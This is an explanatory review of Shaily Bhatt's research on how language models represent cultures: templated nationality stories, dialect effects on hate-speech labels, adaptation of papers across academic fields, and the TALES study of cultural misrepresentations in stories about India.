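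They also trained a classifier to guess a story's nationality. On GPT-4o Mini's intact stories it was almost always right, with an F1 score of 0.968 against 0.005 for random guessing. They then masked the highest-scoring words, first 1% of the vocabulary, then 2% and so on. With 11% masked, the classifier did about as well as random guessing. When they masked random words instead, its F1 score fell more slowly.

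This first step can't establish that a template exists, because the classifier would fail either if the remaining text were the same for every country or if the model picked from a hundred plots at random, whatever the nationality. So the second step measures how alike the remaining stories are.

The paper's toy example is "A cat sat on the table" for one culture and "A dog sat on the floor" for another. Each sentence contains three four-word sequences, and the two sentences share none, so their overlap is 0%. If "cat", "table", "dog" and "floor" are the markers, masking them turns both sentences into "A *mask* sat on the *mask*", and the overlap rises to 100%. Masking "sat" in one sentence and "on" in the other would leave it at 0%. Masking the markers would also leave it at 0% if the second sentence were "The dog ran across a floor".

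The table gives the results for real stories on the same topic for different nationalities.

| Model | Vocabulary masked | Overlap, intact stories | Markers masked | Random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 2.99% | 3.76% | 1.41% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 11% | 1.61% | 2.06% | 0.80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.75% | 1.25% | 0.44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.93% | 1.25% | 0.40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.18% | 2.82% | 1.20% |

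Masking the markers made the stories more alike in every model, while masking random words made them less alike. Bhatt and colleagues take this as evidence that the stories share a narrative under the local details.

### How strong is the evidence for a template?

The overlaps are tiny. On the paper's other measure, the longest run of words that two stories share, GPT-4o Mini rose from 1.35% of a story's length to 1.61%, or from about seven words to eight in a 500-word story. The models were clearly not reusing whole texts with the nouns replaced, and a few shared words in a row may just be a stock phrase. For example, "There lived a young boy named", followed by a marker, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, but it is a common opening for children's stories.

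In stories for 192 nationalities, somebody "became a role model", which suggests that the stories share a moral as well as wording. The phrase "loved to play" was also repeated, but with different sports: baseball in America, cricket in India and hockey in Canada. In one story, a South Korean school was named after the *hanbok*, a traditional dress.

A more persuasive comparison is with stories written for the same country. Once the markers were masked, GPT-4o Mini's stories for different countries had 83% as much four-word overlap as its stories for a single country. Across the five models, the figure ranged from 71% to 89%. So apart from the markers, nationality changed the wording only modestly.

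It did make some difference, though, which counts against the claim that the markers are all that distinguishes the stories. The classifier was trained on intact stories, in which a name often reveals the answer, so it could often do without subtler clues. Training a new classifier on the masked stories would be a stricter test and might well raise the share of markers above 9–17%. The study also has no human-written stories for comparison. If authors from 193 countries wrote English children's stories about honesty, these would share some phrases too, and nobody knows how many words would have to be masked to make them indistinguishable.

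Word overlap can also miss a template, because it would count two stories with the same plot as different if they used different words. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that measuring plots, characters and values directly is future work. They used one short prompt, in English, for a genre that tends to be formulaic anyway. The five models date from 2025 or earlier and much stronger ones now exist, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

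### Offensive markers

The team also checked the markers against SeeGULL, a dataset of national stereotypes that Dev, Dave and Prabhakaran, from the earlier Google study, had helped build. With GPT-4o Mini, at least one marker matched a stereotype for 61 countries. On average, the matches were harmless or neutral for 42 of these countries and offensive for the other 19, which are mostly in Africa and West Asia.

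The paper's abstract is too broad in describing the markers from those 19 countries as offensive on average, because the average covers only markers that match a stereotype. Even in Australia, which had the highest share, fewer than 2% of markers did. Matching single words also ignores context. "Violent" was a marker for Syria, for example, but the word can describe a storm. An innocent explanation is harder to think of for "terrorist", which was a marker of Gemma's children's stories for Lebanon.

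### Evidence from other studies

*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) supports the template finding with evidence from plots. Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o Mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, and combined word counts with close reading of some of them. Most of the stories followed one plot, in which someone living in or newly returned to a small town solves a minor problem by reviving local traditions and organising a community event. In a Norwegian story, the heroine met forest spirits first, and in a Ghanaian one, the young villagers were too absorbed in their smartphones to learn the old dances. Some stories departed from this plot, such as those with Indian heroes who wanted to leave for an education, though many of these heroes came back.

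This study fills the main gap in Bhatt and colleagues' method by showing repetition in the plot itself. But it covers only one model, which was also one of their five. Its prompt was as vague as theirs, specifying only a "potential" Norwegian or Ghanaian story.

More specific prompts may give better results. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for stories from three Indian traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. Rathore compared the 54 outputs with translated originals, using a program that represents each text's meaning as numbers. For both models and all three traditions, the outputs were more similar to originals from the requested tradition (0.55 to 0.66, where 1 is identical) than to those from the other two (0.41 to 0.56).

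Rathore nonetheless calls the result partial homogenisation, because each model's outputs for different traditions also resembled one another, with similarity scores of 0.52 to 0.66. Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the originals are to each other, which none of the study's four analyses measured. With so few outputs, the study is at most a hint that a model writes the generic story when the prompt gives it little detail, and can do better when asked for something specific.

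### When the model has to infer who is speaking

Bhatt and Diaz always named the nationality outright, which they listed as a limitation because people also reveal where they are from by how they write. Bhatt helped study such cues in a project led by Ananya Malik on hate-speech detection, where the speaker's background should usually make no difference. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that dialect changed models' decisions more often than an explicit statement of identity did.

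In an earlier version of the paper, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) took 3,000 sentences from online forums, 600 of them hateful, and marked each for five identities: British, Indian, Singaporean, Jamaican and African-American. The explicit marker was an opening such as "The Indian person said". For the implicit marker, they used Llama 3 8B to rewrite the sentence in dialect, so that "Let's go eat food today" became "Chalo na, let's go eat some food today". They then counted how often a model's classification changed between hateful and not hateful.

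| Model | Flips, identity stated | Flips, dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 8–11% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3–4% | 9–13% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10–13% | 20–23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12–24% | 12–15% |

The ranges cover the five identities. Llama 3 8B was the exception, as an explicit statement affected it more than dialect did for most identities. All four models are now old, but Vedula and colleagues' 2026 tests of stereotypes found a similar pattern, with hints about a person's group producing more bias than naming the group.

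The rewriting itself probably caused some of the dialect flips. The "British" version of one threat to shoot children was a wish to give them a good bashing, so a classifier might reasonably treat the two differently. In 2.5% of cases, Llama refused to rewrite the sentence, and its refusal message replaced it. Even if every refusal caused a flip, GPT-4 Turbo would still have flipped about three times as often for dialect as for stated identity.

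The 2024 version gives conflicting accounts of whether labels changed more often for hateful or harmless sentences. But it reports that when models had first labeled a sentence harmless, African-American and Jamaican markers were more likely than the others to change the label to hateful. A moderation system with that flaw would wrongly remove more of those speakers' posts.

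## What do evaluations designed with community members show?

The nationality-prompt studies measured how texts differed, but nobody from the countries concerned was asked whether the texts were good. In two other doctoral projects, Bhatt and various co-authors first asked people who know a culture well what matters in writing for or about it, then turned the answers into measures and tested models on a large scale. Bhatt's 2022 paper on India had called for this kind of participation, although the earlier project was about a less obvious kind of culture.

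### Research fields as cultures

*Research Borderlands* (Bhatt, August and Antoniak, 2025) treats academic fields as cultures. Each field has unwritten rules, and reviewers may reject a paper that breaks them. The project, which began during Bhatt's internship at the Allen Institute for AI, tested models on rewriting papers for a different field, a task researchers already do themselves.

Of the 78 researchers who answered a preliminary survey, 66 had adapted papers in this way. They nearly always rewrote the introduction, so the team studied introductions. Most also named their communities by field rather than by conference, so the team grouped papers by field. In the nationality studies, by contrast, the people running the studies chose the proxy for culture themselves.

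The team then interviewed ten experienced researchers for an hour each. It asked them to bring two or more versions of an introduction, written for different audiences, and to explain what they had changed. The answers fell into four kinds of norm:

- Structural norms cover length and the use of tables and figures.
- Stylistic norms cover jargon, readability, formality and wordiness. One interviewee thought the word "minorities" had upset reviewers in another field.
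- Rhetorical norms cover numerical evidence, storytelling, the order of the argument and which contribution to put forward. Nine of the ten talked about reframing a paper's contribution.
- Citational norms cover which works an author has to cite, and how. Cognitive scientists write about "mental models" and researchers in human-computer interaction about "folk theories", and each group has its own classic references for a similar idea.

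The team could automate only some of this. They measured jargon with the same association score as in the later study of story markers, but compared fields instead of nationalities. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label each sentence for numerical evidence, and its labels matched human labels about 93% of the time. They found no reliable way to measure wordiness, storytelling or citations, so they left one of the four kinds of norm out of the tests.

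They applied the measures to introductions from 81,178 papers in 11 fields of computer science. Computer vision papers mentioned figures most often, NLP papers mentioned tables most often, and education papers had the most distinctive vocabulary. Formality barely varied across fields. Education was among the fields with the most numerical evidence, although one interviewee had doubted that people in education care about numbers. The likely reason is that the education papers came from computing venues, including a conference on educational data mining, and not from education journals.

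### 550,000 rewrites

For each pair of fields, the team took 100 random introductions from one field, plus the 100 whose vocabulary was closest to the other field's. Five models rewrote each introduction five times for the other field, producing 550,000 rewrites.

The models' rewrites usually contained more of the target field's typical words, although the vocabulary score sometimes fell slightly when an introduction already used many of them. But nearly every other feature changed in the same direction regardless of the field.

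Length is the clearest case. Machine learning introductions average 695 words, compared with 602 in the other fields, so adapting a text for machine learning should usually make it longer. But GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened the random introductions by an average of 364 words, Llama 3.1 8B by 186 and Ministral 8B by 106. Shortening would count as a success if the target field had short introductions.

The models also mentioned fewer tables and figures, made the text harder to read and slightly raised the share of sentences with numerical evidence. Bhatt and colleagues call this homogenisation. Some of it is probably a side effect of the shortening, so these may not all be separate failures. A text that loses half its words will mention fewer figures, and if the sentences with numbers are kept, their share goes up.

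A field's average also may not be the right target. A model that sees only the introduction can truthfully add little to lengthen it. The pairs of introductions that the interviewees brought would be a fairer standard, because they show what an expert does with the same paper. Ten people's papers are too few for statistics, but the survey suggests that many researchers have such pairs.

All 11 fields belong to computer science, and the prompts were zero-shot, with no worked examples for the models. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Six of the ten interviewees liked the idea of a program that comments on a draft as a reviewer from the target field would. One did not want a tool that writes, because they saw writing as part of thinking. Bhatt and colleagues likewise favour assistants that explain a field's conventions over ones that do the whole rewrite.

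### Seven ways to get a culture wrong

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to stories about India. Kirti Bhagat, of the Indian Institute of Science, and Bhatt were the core contributors. Nine people in focus groups and fifteen in individual surveys read English stories that GPT-4 had written about people from their own regions. They marked what seemed wrong and said why, and the researchers sorted the comments into seven categories of misrepresentation. A misrepresentation here is a passage that people from the culture it describes judge to be wrong, implausible, clichéd or oversimplified.

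| Category | In the story | Reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken | Selling meat there would offend religious custom |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for a wedding | Nobody decorates a city for one couple |
| Cliché | Filter coffee is a staple of every South Indian home | Many people there prefer tea |
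| Oversimplification | A wedding in Kolkata has *rangoli* floor art | The local art is *alpana* |
| Factual error | A boy rides a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert there |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | A narrator calls an aunt *Phuphaji* | The word means an aunt's husband |
| Logical error | Maya meets the temple priest, Father Thomas | A Father Thomas would work in a church |

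Next, 108 annotators from 71 places looked for these problems in 540 stories written by six models. Each annotator read five stories of about 1,000 words, set in a place they knew well and in English or their native language. The stories covered 14 languages. The annotators found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories, with an average of 5.4 per story.

The 88% can include stories with no cultural errors, because the categories also cover spelling mistakes and plot holes. Only one trained reader judged each story, and a second might well have marked different passages. The study also had no human-written stories for comparison, and a novelist from Mumbai writing about a village in Odisha would presumably make mistakes too. The differences between models, languages and places are therefore more informative than the total.

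| Model | Misrepresentations per story | Cultural details per story | Share of details misrepresented | Relatability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

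GPT-4 automatically identified cultural details in the stories, meaning words for things like foods, clothes and rituals. Llama made the fewest mistakes per story, but it included barely half as many cultural details as Gemini, and the share it got wrong was nearly twice Gemini's. Counting only errors would therefore reward a model for being vague. Aya came last on most measures, although its developers designed it to be multilingual and multicultural.

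Misrepresentations were 56% more frequent in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil than in English. In nine languages with less text available for training, such as Odia and Sindhi, they were four times as frequent. Much of that increase comes from bad grammar and wrong words. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in the nine languages, which Bhagat and colleagues attribute to those stories having fewer cultural details. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more misrepresentation than those set in cities of over a million.

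### Do the models not know, or not use what they know?

A model might put a statue in the wrong town because it has no information about the statue, or because it has the information but fails to use it while writing. More training text about India would help only in the first case.

To find out, Bhagat and colleagues turned the annotations into questions. For example, one story placed the statue of Paona Brajabashi at the Polo Ground, and the annotator pointed out that it stands in the Khongjom War Memorial. This became a question about where in Manipur the statue is. After 61 people checked the questions GPT-4.1 had drafted, 568 remained in English and 1,115 in Indian languages. On average, the six models correctly answered 76.9% of the English questions and 59.8% of those in Indian languages. Bhagat and colleagues infer that most misrepresentations come from models failing to apply knowledge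 they have.

Those averages can't establish this on their own, because a model might correctly answer questions about other models' mistakes but not about its own. However, the researchers also tested each model on only the questions that came from its own stories, and the averages hardly moved, at about 76% in English and 60% in Indian languages. The English result is fairly good evidence for the inference, since those questions covered the models' own mistakes.

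Bhagat and colleagues say that the matched scores stay within five points of the overall ones, but the English score of Gemini, the best-performing model, drops from 86.3% to 78.0%. They suggest that the closed models' mistakes led to harder questions. Another possible explanation is that Gemini's mistakes cluster where its knowledge is limited. Comparing all six models on Gemini's questions would help decide between these explanations.

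Guessing also inflates the English results, because about 43% of the English questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false, compared with 28% of those in Indian languages. The questions also contain hints that a model doesn't get when writing a story. For example, one asks which of three Odia dishes people don't usually serve at wedding feasts, so the model can infer that one of them is out of place.

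The inference is much weaker for Indian languages, where the models failed four in ten of the questions drawn from their own mistakes, and Aya failed nearly two-thirds. A lack of knowledge could explain many of those mistakes, so the claim in the paper's introduction that the gap is not due to a lack of knowledge is too sweeping.

Other researchers have since found similar gaps and disagree about what they mean. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), GPT-4o mini chose the right option for 87.0% of multiple-choice questions but gave a fully correct explanation in only 2.3% of its open-ended answers. The paper concludes that models have not learned Igbo culture in any language. That reading is also fair, since someone who can pick the right answer but can't explain it may not know much. *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test about food, warns that comparing two question formats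 can't fully separate the effects of a harder format from a failure to use knowledge.

Studies that look inside models or change how they work provide stronger support. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) covers 18 open models and myths from ten cultures. A classifier reading the models' internal activity identified the right detail 79% of the time. The models picked it from a list 67% of the time but produced it unaided only 26%. Much of the information was present inside the models, and most of the loss occurred when they had to write the answer.

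In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), models first listed the culturally specific terms in a sentence, with explanations and suggested translations. Their translations improved when they used this list to translate the sentence. The experiment was small. Because the models wrote the lists themselves, new knowledge can't explain the improvement. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports a similar result for conversation. Models reliably inferred a user's background, but adapted their answers to it only when guided to reason about it.

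The same method would be easy to try on the *TALES* stories. A model could write down what it knows about weddings in Odisha before describing one. The original prompts gave little more than a place and a plot, and Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge that richer prompts might change the error rate. They also note that their categories came from English stories by a single model, so stories in other languages might need new ones.

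### The case against trivia

A quiz about a culture is a poor guide to how models will serve people if they can pass it and still misrepresent that culture. *Culture is Everywhere*, a position paper led by Juhyun Oh, extends this argument. Bhatt contributed to the overall idea and wrote the first drafts of the section on what to evaluate.

Besides objecting to trivia tests, they give examples of cultural assumptions in tests that look neutral. An earlier analysis had found that 28% of MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, requires culturally sensitive knowledge. Email-writing tasks can also contain such assumptions. In Korea, a message to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather, but benchmarks based on English practice rarely check for that. Chinese and Japanese raters tend towards the middle of a satisfaction scale while Americans readily give high scores,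 so the same score can reflect different levels of satisfaction.

Oh and colleagues therefore want researchers to examine the cultural assumptions behind every choice in an evaluation, including the task, measure, language and conversational style. They also want the people affected to help define the tasks and standards, which goes beyond hiring a more varied set of annotators.

If each community sets its own standard, it becomes hard to compare models or to tell whether a new one is better. *Back to the Communities* (2025) ran into this problem with image generators. The researchers had planned a benchmark but gave it up after participants showed them that a rigid checklist would miss too much. Instead, groups with a shared background rated and discussed images of their own culture.

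Members of a community also disagree with one another. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes scoring guides that researchers built from workshops, leaving out the criteria that participants disputed. This makes the guides usable, but the disputed criteria may be the ones that matter most to some members.

In partial reply, Oh and colleagues accept that existing benchmarks are useful for comparing general abilities, and propose adding tests of cultural failures in the style of CheckList. They want evaluations to allow for several valid views, but concede that covering the range of views in a society would be expensive. They say they are not asking for every cultural norm to be accepted uncritically, but they don't explain how an evaluator should decide which norms to reject. Theirs is a position paper and contains no experiment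 to show that the approach works.

*TALES* makes models easier to compare, because local readers applied one shared set of categories and the results can be used to rank models. The cost was not prohibitive. Annotators were paid 1,000 rupees each, and judging all 540 stories cost 108,000 rupees, or very roughly $1,200, excluding training, question checking and the researchers' own time.

But the cost recurs because people have to read the new stories that each new model writes. Others can reuse the question bank cheaply, but it is a set of short questions about cultural facts, much like the tests that Oh and colleagues criticise. A model could answer every question correctly and still write a story that puts Father Thomas in a temple. Using another model to read the stories would save money, but Oh and colleagues warn that an AI judge brings its own cultural assumptions.

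### Participation and "alignment"

Bhatt writes on a personal website that technology can benefit society only if the people it is meant for help make it. The two community studies partly meet this condition, because participants decided what counted as a norm or a mistake. But the researchers chose the questions and the models and decided what to do with the results, which is closer to consultation than to shared control.

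Bhatt's volunteer work concerns who gets to be a researcher. Bhatt co-organised Widening NLP, which supports underrepresented groups in the field, and helps run workshops for Queer in AI, which promotes inclusion. The author page *Shaily Bhatt* lists Bhatt as a co-editor of the Widening NLP workshop proceedings for 2022 and 2023 and the Queer in AI proceedings for 2025. Bhatt also co-organises a mentoring programme at the Language Technologies Institute, offers to help undergraduates who want to try research, and since 2021 has kept a public collection of advice on applying to graduate school. Bhatt says volunteering has shaped these views about access and the effects of technology. This work also fits the argument in *Culture is Everywhere* that researchers' backgrounds influence what they think of measuring.

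Bhatt now describes the doctoral work as evaluating the "alignment" of AI systems, meaning how well a system serves different users in the tasks they bring to it. In 2024, Bhatt wrote of "user and task centered alignment". In AI safety, "alignment" usually refers to whether a system pursues the goals its developers intend.

The current research looks for evidence of this in conversations, judging how well the system is doing from what people say and do over several turns. It accounts for differences in culture, language, expertise and familiarity with the subject. This would avoid hiring new readers for each model, but the problem with rating scales is likely to return in another form, because one user may complain about a bad answer while another politely thanks the chatbot and leaves. As of early December 2026, Bhatt appears to have published no paper or talk on the feedback research and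 made no public statement on wider AI risk or governance.
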